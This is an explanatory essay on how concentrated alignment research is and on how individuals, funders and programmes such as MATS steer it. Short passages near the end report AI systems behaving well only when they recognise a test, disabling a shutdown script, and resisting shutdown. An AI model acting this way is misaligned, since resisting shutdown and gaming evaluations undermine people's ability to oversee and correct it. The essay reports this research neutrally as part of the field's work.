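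Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester made invariant theory a major subject in Britain in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Paul Gordan became its leading figure in Germany. Much of the work was long calculations to find all the basic invariants of a given type of expression. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite set of basic invariants always exists, without calculating it. Within a few decades, hardly anyone called themselves an invariant theorist. The usual explanation is that Hilbert had solved the main problem.

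The sociologist Charles Fisher disagreed. In a 1966 paper on the death of the theory and in *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), he traced the careers of the remaining specialists in Britain, Germany and the United States. He argued that the subject died because they did not produce successors. The careers of its leaders fit his argument well. Britain had no research doctorate until 1917, so Cayley and Sylvester had little chance to train specialists there. Sylvester did attract students at Johns Hopkins, but he returned to England in 1883. Gordan's most famous student, Emmy Noether, wrote her thesis on invariants and then turned to abstract algebra, which she helped to create.

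Fisher pointed out that a field can survive losing its main goal. Hilbert also led a programme to prove that mathematics was consistent and complete, and Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible. Hilbert and others kept working on mathematical logic because many other questions remained. In Fisher's view, arguments about whether a theory is important or too laborious are really disputes between groups of mathematicians, and they end only when one of the groups disappears.

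Fisher's evidence is weaker than Azoulay's, because he studied a single field and had nothing to compare it with. A hostile reviewer of his 1966 paper, *The death of a mathematical theory*, made this complaint among many others. The reviewer asked whether invariant theory was any more dead than, say, the calculus that universities had taught 70 years earlier, and pointed out that other branches of mathematics had absorbed the theory's essential parts. In the reviewer's view, the real loss was the "symbolic method", an ingenious notation for calculating invariants. The reviewer thought it would have died anyway because its uses were too narrow, but hoped someone might revive it one day. Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota published a modern version in 1984.

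The dispute is partly about what it means for a field to die. The results of invariant theory survived because people in other fields needed them, but its community of specialists disappeared and its characteristic method fell out of use for most of a century. An alignment agenda could end the same way, with its findings absorbed into ordinary machine learning and nobody left pursuing its original aim. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether the aim still mattered.

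### What a group needs to outlive its founders

Nicholas Mullins, another sociologist, developed a model of how such communities form. He started with the phage group, biologists whose work on viruses that infect bacteria helped found molecular biology, and later extended the model to schools of American sociology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out its four stages.

In the first stage, which Mullins confusingly calls the normal stage, a few scientists have come to see a problem in a new way but may not know each other. In the second, the network, pairs and trios discuss their work regularly and begin to recruit students. If they have some success and agree on a programme, the network can become a cluster. A cluster usually has at least three researchers with doctorates working at one institution, along with their students, and its members see themselves as a group. The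 last stage is a specialty, with regular training and jobs for people in that line of work. By then, the students have successful careers and have spread to other institutions.

Most groups never get that far. According to Mullins, a group needs an intellectual programme to guide its research, a place to train students, and money. It also needs an organisational leader, who keeps the group together and moves its programme forward. The intellectual leader, who supplies the ideas, can be a different person. Publication records mostly reveal intellectual leaders. Someone who raised the money and found posts for the students might appear on few papers, yet the group could fall apart without them.

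The stage a group has reached should also affect how much it loses when a leader leaves. A cluster still relies on personal contacts and often on one institution, so losing one person may break it up, whereas a specialty can fill the vacancy from its own trainees. This is an inference from Mullins's model, which has limited support. Harvey notes that Mullins supported its wider use with only a few unsystematic examples and did not try to explain how groups get their resources. Still, the inference fits the invariant theorists, who had a programme and famous leaders but never secured a steady supply of successors.

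### Whether the findings carry over to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently from the life sciences. Alignment differs in several ways, including scale. One of the subfields they studied contained about 76 papers, which is closer to a single technique than to an agenda such as scalable oversight. Their findings are therefore most relevant to what happens inside an agenda when a leading figure goes. Fisher and Mullins are more relevant to whether the agenda survives, though their evidence is weaker.

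Alignment can recruit from machine learning, a much larger field where many researchers already have the necessary skills. If some of them switched to alignment after a star left, their move might also be worth more than the moves in medicine, where a paper gained by one subfield was roughly a paper lost by another. People who think alignment is neglected would see such a move as a gain even if the total number of papers stayed the same.

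It is less clear whether newcomers would enter alignment. Many alignment researchers know each other and have worked together, and in the life sciences, tight-knit subfields drew about half as many extra papers from outsiders as loose ones, although that difference could be due to chance. Alignment is also young, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. They did not test this. If they are right, newcomers who ignored the existing literature might do less good in alignment than they did in medicine, where the basic framework had been settled for decades.

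Most losses of researchers in alignment are moves between employers, not deaths. If a researcher's fame alone deters outsiders, it will still deter them after the researcher changes jobs. Former collaborators can also still ask the researcher for advice, so a move should harm them less than a death would and leave less of an opening for outsiders. A move to a job where the researcher publishes nothing is more like a death. Outsiders may then feel free to enter, but the researcher is still thinking about the problem and could return with several years of unpublished results.

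Control of resources is a bigger obstacle to applying the findings. An American medical researcher can apply to the NIH for money to work on a dead star scientist's topic. At an AI company, managers decide who gets computing time and access to unreleased models, and they can appoint a successor from the existing team within days. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. They tested this on subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, the closest thing to big science in their data, and got estimates similar to those for other subfields. But these subfields were only a tenth of the sample, so the test was weak, and hospitals that run a trial together are not much like a company guarding its latest model from competitors. The economists leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research.

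The difference matters less for work that needs few resources. Someone outside the companies can write a theoretical paper or experiment on a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders could enter after a leading theorist left the field, much as they did in medicine. But if the head of an interpretability team left, the company would probably decide what happened next, and an outsider with a better idea might have to get hired before trying it on the newest models. Private donors could have a similar effect on non-profits, since a few grantmakers who trusted the departed researcher's allies would be in much the same position as the allies on NIH panels.

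The effects in medicine took years to appear, and the outsiders' gain was still growing five years after a death. For someone who left alignment in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, those five years would end only now. What outsiders have done since then is hard to separate from the growth of the whole field. Alignment researchers could react faster than medical researchers, since they often post results online without waiting for a journal, and many do not depend on multi-year grants. But reading an unfamiliar literature and finding a good problem in it still takes time. If that is what slowed newcomers in medicine, an alignment agenda could be out of date before outsiders had made much difference to it.

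## How concentrated alignment research is

How easily the field could replace a leading researcher depends partly on how many people work in it and how they are spread. A public list of technical AI safety organisations from September 2025 has 70 entries. Those still active have roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. AI safety is broader than alignment, and the list includes firms that protect AI systems from hackers and a group that forecasts AI progress.

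The number has grown quickly. The list's compiler had estimated about 300 people in 2022, and the compiler's data fit growth of about 21% a year, which would mean roughly 740 people by September 2026. An earlier post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, also estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers in the world, with about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make AI more capable.

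### How people are spread over organisations

The list includes three groups that it marks as closed in 2024: MIRI's technical research, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Apart Research, which runs short research projects for newcomers, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Dropping the closed groups and the smaller Apart entry leaves 66 organisations with 614 people.

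| Organisation | People | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8.1% |
| Anthropic | 40 | 6.5% |
| Apart Research | 40 | 6.5% |
| METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own | 31 | 5.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 4.9% |
| The other 61 organisations | 423 | 68.9% |

The five largest organisations employ 31% of the people. That figure doesn't reflect how the rest are divided among the other 61, so economists often use a measure that includes every organisation. They square each organisation's share of the total, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. The result is the effective number of organisations, which is the number of equal-sized ones that would be just as concentrated. If two organisations each have half the people, it is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 1 ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2, because the field is close to having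 a single employer.

For the 66 organisations, the same calculation can use headcounts directly:

614² ÷ (50² + 40² + 40² + 31² + 30² + …) = 376,996 ÷ 12,516 ≈ 30

The field is therefore about as concentrated as one with 30 organisations of equal size. American competition regulators use the same sum of squares to judge mergers, and by their standard alignment research is spread out, since even a moderately concentrated market has an effective number below ten.

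These organisations have a median of only five people, however, and 38 of the 66 have five or fewer. Those 38 employ 128 people, about a fifth of the total. Five of the 38 have just one person.

In a group that small, one person often chooses the problem, raises the money and supervises everyone else. The list identifies 15 of its 66 entries by a single researcher's name, such as David Bau's interpretability group or Steven Byrnes, who works alone. Those 15 entries include 100 people in total. Most are university groups, where the students would suffer if their professor left, as German doctoral students did in the 1930s. Of the 66 organisations, 43 date from 2022 or later, so most have probably never had to replace a founder.

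An effective number of 30 thus describes how staff are spread, but is little guide to how many people set directions. A four-person group that follows its founder counts the same as four people in a company team who could carry on without any one of them. However, a field with dozens of small groups, each following a different founder, would not depend much on any single founder. Each group would be fragile, but the field would lose only a small part of its work if one closed.

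Headcount also understates the influence of small groups whose ideas spread. The list counts three people at Truthful AI, Owain Evans's group in Berkeley. Early in 2025, Jan Betley, Evans and others reported that training a language model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which they called emergent misalignment. By November it was a research topic in its own right, with between 10 and 50 people working on it, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field.

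### What the headcount leaves out

The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations and visited their websites to estimate their staff. An academic who works on technical safety objected that this counts people at self-described safety organisations but misses university researchers who do similar work under another name or split their time between alignment and other questions about language models. The compiler agreed. The list also has only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, although Arb Research describe academic safety research in China as growing. Since most university groups are small, adding the missing ones would make the field look less concentrated.

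Better figures for the companies would probably do the opposite. The list gives OpenAI 15 people, which is hard to believe because that is fewer than it gives Stanford's Center for AI Safety and the same as it gives David Krueger's academic group. Arb Research name 17 people working on safety at OpenAI and 29 at Google DeepMind, and describe these as only "some names". They found 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including groups that work on misuse and on the welfare of AI models. If the company had only 40 safety staff, those teams would average about three people each.

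Company websites rarely show how many people work on safety, and outsiders have few other sources. Arb Research estimated that safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies it compared, and less than 1% at one. These figures are upper limits, but 2% of a company with 3,000 employees would still be 60 people, more than any organisation on the list has.

MATS trains new researchers, and Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI provide shared offices and run programmes, so these three entries are not research teams in the usual sense. The list includes 48 people at the three, but the researchers who pass through them work on many different agendas. Dropping all three would barely change the effective number, since none is among the five largest.

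MIRI is also a borderline case. The list treats its technical work as closed and counts MIRI separately as an advocacy group, but in June 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that it still had a very small alignment research team.

### How people are spread over agendas

Counting agendas gives a different picture, because two people at different organisations may work on the same problem and one company may work on a dozen. Arb Research sorted a year of papers and blog posts, up to November 2025, into 74 agendas. These are narrow, and interpretability alone accounts for 14, including one for comparing a model before and after extra training and another for detecting lies.

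The reviewers estimated how many full-time equivalents were working on 63 of the 74 agendas. Most estimates are wide ranges, such as 10 to 50, so the table sorts the agendas by the upper end.

| Upper end of the staff estimate | Number of agendas |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 18 |
| 11 to 50 | 27 |
| 51 to 100 | 13 |
| More than 100 | 5 |
| No estimate | 11 |

Eighteen agendas therefore have at most ten people each, even on the generous reading. Eight of these are theoretical, and four deal with societies of many AI systems and people. The review's only other theoretical agenda, which studies the mathematical foundations of agency, has no estimate. The largest agendas are mostly practical: attacking models to find their weaknesses, testing what they can do, building filters against misuse, and reverse-engineering networks.

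Three agendas have only one researcher listed. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping that AI designers could build in something similar. Abram Demski works on how an AI system that modifies itself could keep its original aims. Jeremy Gillen is the only name listed under corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down a system. Another agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, lists three people.

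An agenda listed under one researcher's name may have several contributors. Under Byrnes's agenda, the reviewers also list work by Seth Herd, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead. Some of them may have started from Byrnes's writings, and others may have arrived at similar questions on their own. If Byrnes stopped, the first group would lose a source of ideas, but the second group's work might change little.

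Neel Nanda is named in five of the review's 14 interpretability agendas, more than anyone else. His listing under "other interpretability" is doubtful, because that entry has the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people as the entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which looks like a copying error. Nanda clearly belongs under "pragmatic interpretability". The ten names also include the philosopher David Chalmers, whose listed paper belongs under "other interpretability".

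The entry for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists three pieces of work by a total of 47 different people. Nanda is an author of two: the announcement of his team's change of direction and a paper with Been Kim and others on models that help people understand them. The third, on finding a model's hidden objectives, has 35 authors, including Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Evan Hubinger. The number of authors suggests a broad agenda, but Nanda, Leike, Olah and Hubinger are four of the field's best-known researchers, and author lists don't show who chose the problems.

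The outputs are spread more evenly than the staff estimates might suggest. The review has 772 listings across its 74 agendas, including repeats, because one paper can belong to several agendas. Attacks on models account for 57 listings. Sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features that people can interpret, accounts for 44. The effective number of agendas, calculated from listings instead of employees, is about 42. The nine theoretical agendas together have 65 listings, or 8%.

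These figures depend heavily on how the reviewers drew the boundaries between agendas. Their *Methodology* says that an agenda may consist of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They split and merged many of the headings by hand. They also describe the 2025 headings as "in general less charisma-based" than the previous year's, and more about the type of solution. Because of that change, a comparison of the two years could show fewer one-person agendas even if nobody had changed what they work on.

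The lists also contain errors. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. The same paper on inoculation prompting, the practice of asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better later, appears under two agendas with different lead authors. Small differences in how often a name appears therefore mean little. The broad pattern is more reliable, because it would take many errors to make the theoretical agendas look large.

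### How researchers are linked

A field may have many organisations and agendas but still depend on a few people to carry ideas between them. One way to look for such people is to examine who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used this method in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to study the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased decisions and of who should answer for them.

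The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that used at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then classified as being about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. The network contains only the 4,564 authors with two or more of these papers, since most of the others would have had too few links to analyse.

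Two authors are linked if they wrote a paper together. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, but Ana has never written with Chloe, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors ran through the 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, and 88.1% ran through the top 5%.

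Co-authorship networks nearly always contain a few people with very many co-authors, and short paths tend to run through them, so numbers that sound this extreme may not be unusual. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two null models, randomised versions that show what would arise by chance. In one, they kept every link but shuffled the labels that marked people as safety or ethics researchers. In the other, they kept each person's number of links but randomised whom those links led to. They then removed the best-connected authors from all three networks, 50 at a time.

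| Share of safety–ethics paths carried by... | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1%, with nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 1%, with 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| the top 1%, with 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| the top 5%, with nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| the top 5%, with 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
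| the top 5%, with 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With nobody removed, the top 1% carry only five percentage points more in the real network than when the labels are random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than the divide between safety and ethics. The gap between the real network and the rewired one is larger, about 20 points, because who works with whom makes the best-connected authors more central than their number of links alone would.

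Roytburg and Miller also say that the links between the fields are extremely fragile, because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once 100 authors are removed. But it also falls to zero in both null models. The likely reason is that the top 1% is about 46 people, and removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes all of them.

Their figures for the top 5% don't support their claim that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the null models. After 200 removals, that group's share has dropped by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. A drop in this share is also an odd measure of fragility, because it can mean that the surviving paths now run through other people, as one would hope in a robust network.

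Their evidence that the two communities are separate is better. After five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. They also report that 83.1% of links join people in the same category. These data do show a divide, but slightly more than half of the researchers in the network (2,328) had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

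None of this shows who sets the direction of alignment research. Someone who connects safety and ethics researchers may have no influence on what alignment researchers study, and a theorist who writes alone has no links in the network, whatever their influence. The study also leaves out papers that weren't published at one of the 12 conferences, as well as blog posts and company reports, where much alignment work first appears. To test whether alignment research depends on a few people, someone would have to build a network of alignment researchers that includes their forum posts, then check whether people changed topics when a well-connected author left.

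### Who counts as working on alignment

All these measures assume some agreement about who belongs to the field. In *PSA*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, Nguyen and Peter Barnett (username peterbarnett) argued that almost nobody was working on alignment. They used "alignment" to mean making sure that superintelligent systems, far more capable than people, have human values or follow human instructions. They had recently talked to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was doing this.

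Their very short first list had the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, a new organisation, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They classed most other safety research as indirect work, including tests of what models can do and methods for containing models that might be misaligned. They later added parts of Google DeepMind to the list, followed by a line of question marks. They also decided that the title was "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody was directly working on aligning superintelligence.

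Christiano, whose organisation came first on the list, disagreed in a reply to *PSA*. He estimated that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, fewer than many would think but "far from 'almost nobody'". He counted research on supervising models, on how they generalise from their training, on interpretability, and on searching for bad behaviour. Such work may not hold up for systems of unlimited ability, but he expected many of its lessons to remain useful as AI improves. He also said he might suggest building model organisms of misalignment to someone who asked how best to work on alignment.

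His reply carries some weight because a narrow definition would have flattered him by making his organisation one of the few in the world working on the real problem. He agreed with part of the complaint, saying that machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalue methods meant to work at any level of capability, but he still counted the rest of the work as alignment.

Other replies questioned which research the post counted. One asked why the Alignment Research Center's ambitious attempt to explain neural networks should count when attempts that build on today's interpretability methods did not. Another questioned why debate between AI systems counted, since it produces training signals and would not by itself align a system of unlimited ability. The same person pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" could mean aligning any system, however capable, or only the first superintelligent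 ones, which could then help align their successors. The second task may be much easier, and many more people could claim to be working on it.

The choice changes the concentration figures as well as the headcount. A narrow version can include only the groups classed in the 2025 list as theoretical or as working on the foundations of agency. These four groups have 12 people in total, including four at the Alignment Research Center. This leaves out Sequent, the theorists at Google DeepMind and the independent researchers, so it is smaller than the group Nguyen and Barnett had in mind.

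A broader count could also include the people who train companies' current models to behave well. Arb Research estimated that there are more than 500 of them "in some sense", but nobody has published how they are divided among companies. The last row below adds an assumed 100 people each at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI to those already on the list, so it may count some people twice.

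| Who counts | People | Effective number of organisations | Share at the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory groups only | 12 | 3 | 100% (only four exist) |
| Everyone on the cleaned list | 614 | 30 | 31% |
| The list plus 500 people who train current models | 1,114 | 15 | 53% |

The field looks more concentrated under either the narrow or the broad definition than it does in the full list. Under the narrow definition, the people who matter most are theorists with their own research programmes, and the best-known of the four groups is pursuing one of Christiano's ideas. Under the broad definition, more than half of the field works for five companies, so the people with the most say over its direction might be executives who have never written an alignment paper.

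## How individuals steer what alignment researchers work on

Executives can move researchers to a new problem by changing a budget. Most other prominent people in alignment have to persuade others, by publishing a problem that people want to solve, training newcomers, advising donors or arguing on forums. Those who lead a team inside a company can also assign work directly.

### Stating a problem that others adopt

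Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while he was at OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains that he wanted to distinguish his work from research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Most interpretability research at the time used these maps to study image classifiers, but other researchers had begun to doubt them. Olah wanted to work out what algorithm a network's neurons and connections carry out. He had no authority over anyone outside his team, but he and his colleagues published worked examples that others could copy, first at OpenAI and from 2021 at Anthropic.

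In October 2023, Anthropic researchers drew attention to another research problem by publishing their work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-up works from the next year or so, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hoagy Cunningham and four others had published the same method at about the same time, so the method would probably have caught on without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly.

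People who state a problem can't control what others do with it. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to set his work apart from saliency methods, but researchers who call their work mechanistic now use some of those methods too, and many apply the word to any study of a model's internals. Different groups have also started to write lists of open problems together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors at Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several other institutions.

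### Supervising newcomers

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*. For summer 2026 it planned its largest programme up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). Applications rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025.

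Neel Nanda alone has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, close to one in eight of everyone MATS has supported, even though the program has almost as many mentors as fellows. His influence reaches a little further because Arthur Conmy, a Google DeepMind colleague who runs a separate stream, also interviews people from Nanda's application round whom Nanda can't take.

Applicants to MATS first take its tests, then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer. How fellows get their topics varies by stream.

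| Stream in summer 2026 | How fellows get a topic |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign the direction, and fellows have freedom over tactics |
| Control of possibly misaligned AI systems | The mentor proposes several projects, but fellows can suggest their own |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and fellow decide together, within the centre's research goals |
| Abram Demski's agent foundations stream | Demski and the fellow settle on a topic by the second week |
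| A shared stream with mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere | Dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before ranking them |

In the shared stream, whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and makes the main decisions at each milestone. Fellows can pitch ideas too, but established researchers propose most of the projects. There are many to choose from, though, so a fellow who dislikes one researcher's agenda can choose another's.

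Most fellows stay in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a survey that 72 alumni answered in early to mid-2024. It found that 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to reply. MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs one of these, Apollo Research, says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

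That claim comes from someone well placed to judge, but it describes dependence on a programme rather than on a mentor. The alumni figures also don't show how many people kept working on their mentor's topic. A mentor has the most control during the 12-week main programme and the 6-to-12-month extension that some fellows get. After that, an employer usually has more say.

### Leading a team inside a company

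The head of a company team can assign people to a problem, and may be able to give them a model that nobody outside the company can examine. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on their existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team of five identified a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising tests, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. Outsiders could not have run this experiment because they had no access to the model's internals.

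Much other work needs no special access. Nanda's team studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. The non-profit Palisade Research then found, without access to the models' internals, that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

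Team leaders also answer to other people in the company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Nanda and his colleagues say they have a lot of autonomy at Google and did not change direction to prove they were useful to the company. Both accounts may be true, since companies differ and an employer has little reason to interfere with a team whose plans already suit it.

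### Deciding who gets grants

Outside the companies, alignment research relies heavily on donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The estimates in the table come from the mid-2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
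| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | under 30 | about 60 |

Coefficient's share is about 72% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated the same way as the effective number of organisations, rises from about 1.8 to about 2.7, which is still far below the 30 for the organisations that employ the researchers.

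These are rough figures for AI safety as a whole, including policy work, and the funders sometimes give to one another. The 2026 figures are forecasts. The newest large funder, the OpenAI Foundation, also prioritizes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so much of its money may go to other causes. New funders do not always bring new donors. For example, Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, gets some of its first money from Moskovitz.

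Coefficient's influence also goes beyond its own grants. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it advises more than 20 other donors. It funds MATS and is the main funder of Transformer, which published the essay criticising the field's insularity.

Individual employees at Coefficient have a lot of discretion. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a staff member, estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, possibly more than $100 million. Some grants go to people who apply, often after the grantmaker has reshaped the proposal, and some renew earlier grants. Increasingly, staff identify a gap themselves, find someone to found an organisation to fill it, and help them start. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up time for this. If the staff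 have spotted the right gap, work on it can start years sooner, but someone with an idea they haven't thought of now has one fewer way to get it funded.

The beliefs behind these choices also came partly from a few people. Coefficient employed a team to investigate questions such as how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Joe Carlsmith wrote several of the team's reports and eventually led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls that the team published its reasoning so that sceptics could point out errors, but expected that most of its audience would never read it in depth. He then joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

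Funders have not always steered the field well. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on the view that AI progress was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it is glad the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of it. Coefficient has also struggled to hire enough grantmakers to spend its money. This puzzled one reader of the recruitment post, who could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The staff member replied that some groups want other donors, some fall below Coefficient's bar, and some are waiting until someone has time to assess them.

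### Getting attention on forums

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in online chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. A well-known person could reach much of the community with a single post. The AI Alignment Forum restricts who can post. Newcomers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. But forum posts could miss researchers outside the community. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many academics who studied language models didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community was growing.

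Researchers whose views get attention do not always persuade others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued against mechanistic interpretability for years and left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Although he was well known and his argument was easy to find, research on mechanistic interpretability kept growing for at least four more years.

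### How mechanistic interpretability grew

The best count of that growth in mechanistic interpretability comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Khanbayov and Kurban extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences and found 13 papers on the topic in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the topic's share rose from about 11 to 51 papers in every 10,000. These counts miss nearly everything on the forums, as well as papers whose keywords don't include the term. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in 2025, said the number of people in the field had grown from "a handful" to "hundreds" over five years.

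Some of the growth came from researchers relabeling their work. Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text, had studied how language models work internally since at least 2016. They held a popular workshop on the subject in 2018, and their main conference gave it its own track in 2020. Olah's followers came to language models later, and some repeated work the academics had already published. The academics complained about this on social media, but many then began to call their own work mechanistic.

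Saphra and Wiegreffe give a joking but plausible account of how the agenda spread: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss AI risk over meals. Charities offered millions of dollars in grants, students arrived already wanting to work on the topic, and professors had good reason to say yes. As evidence, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite grant databases, a newspaper story and a professor's remark about what prospective PhD students find exciting. Nobody surveyed the students, so it is hard to say how many would have studied language models' internals anyway under an older name.

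Hendrycks's charge that Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers drove the surge comes from AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The essay makes the charge in passing and gives no figures on grants or hiring. It argues that attention should depend mainly on a method's track record, not on those people's sentiments, and most of it argues that mechanistic interpretability's record is very poor. It also suggests that the agenda is popular partly because mathematically minded researchers like the idea of a complete, orderly explanation. Hendrycks has an interest in the argument, since he helped develop a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons at once.

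The claim about grantmakers has some support, because the grants exist and Coefficient pays for some of the training. The claim about Anthropic's leaders is harder to assess. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published a much-discussed essay urging more interpretability research, but the deadlines for most of that year's conferences had already passed, so the essay can't have caused much of the jump to 100 papers. Anthropic's earlier research papers are a more likely cause, and they influenced people at least partly because the results looked promising.

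Enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability had also spread well beyond one company before 2025. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about three kinds of work: mechanistic interpretability, governance research and tests of models' behaviour. The interviewees may have formed that view independently or picked it up from one another. Some of them said the field had made the mistake of having too little independent thought.

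### DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features. The team expected a detector built from these features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for making models forget dangerous knowledge. They were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. In March 2025 the team announced it was giving the technique lower priority.

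The broader change came that December, when Nanda, Smith and their colleagues wrote that reverse-engineering a whole network still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. They advised researchers to pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, even if those don't involve the model's internals. One example of a proxy task is finding out whether a model has a secret goal that other researchers gave it. The team still wanted some people to pursue full reverse-engineering, but thought the typical interpretability researcher should become more pragmatic. Nanda also presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

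The main example in the DeepMind post by Nanda's team was the Sonnet 4.5 project, which Lindsey's team at Anthropic had already finished. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was following Nanda when Lindsey announced new priorities a year later. Lindsey had also commented on a draft of the post, which credits Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the academics Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, and others with making many of the same points earlier. Ideas seem to have gone back and forth among a few well-connected groups, with Nanda's team writing the best-known statement of them.

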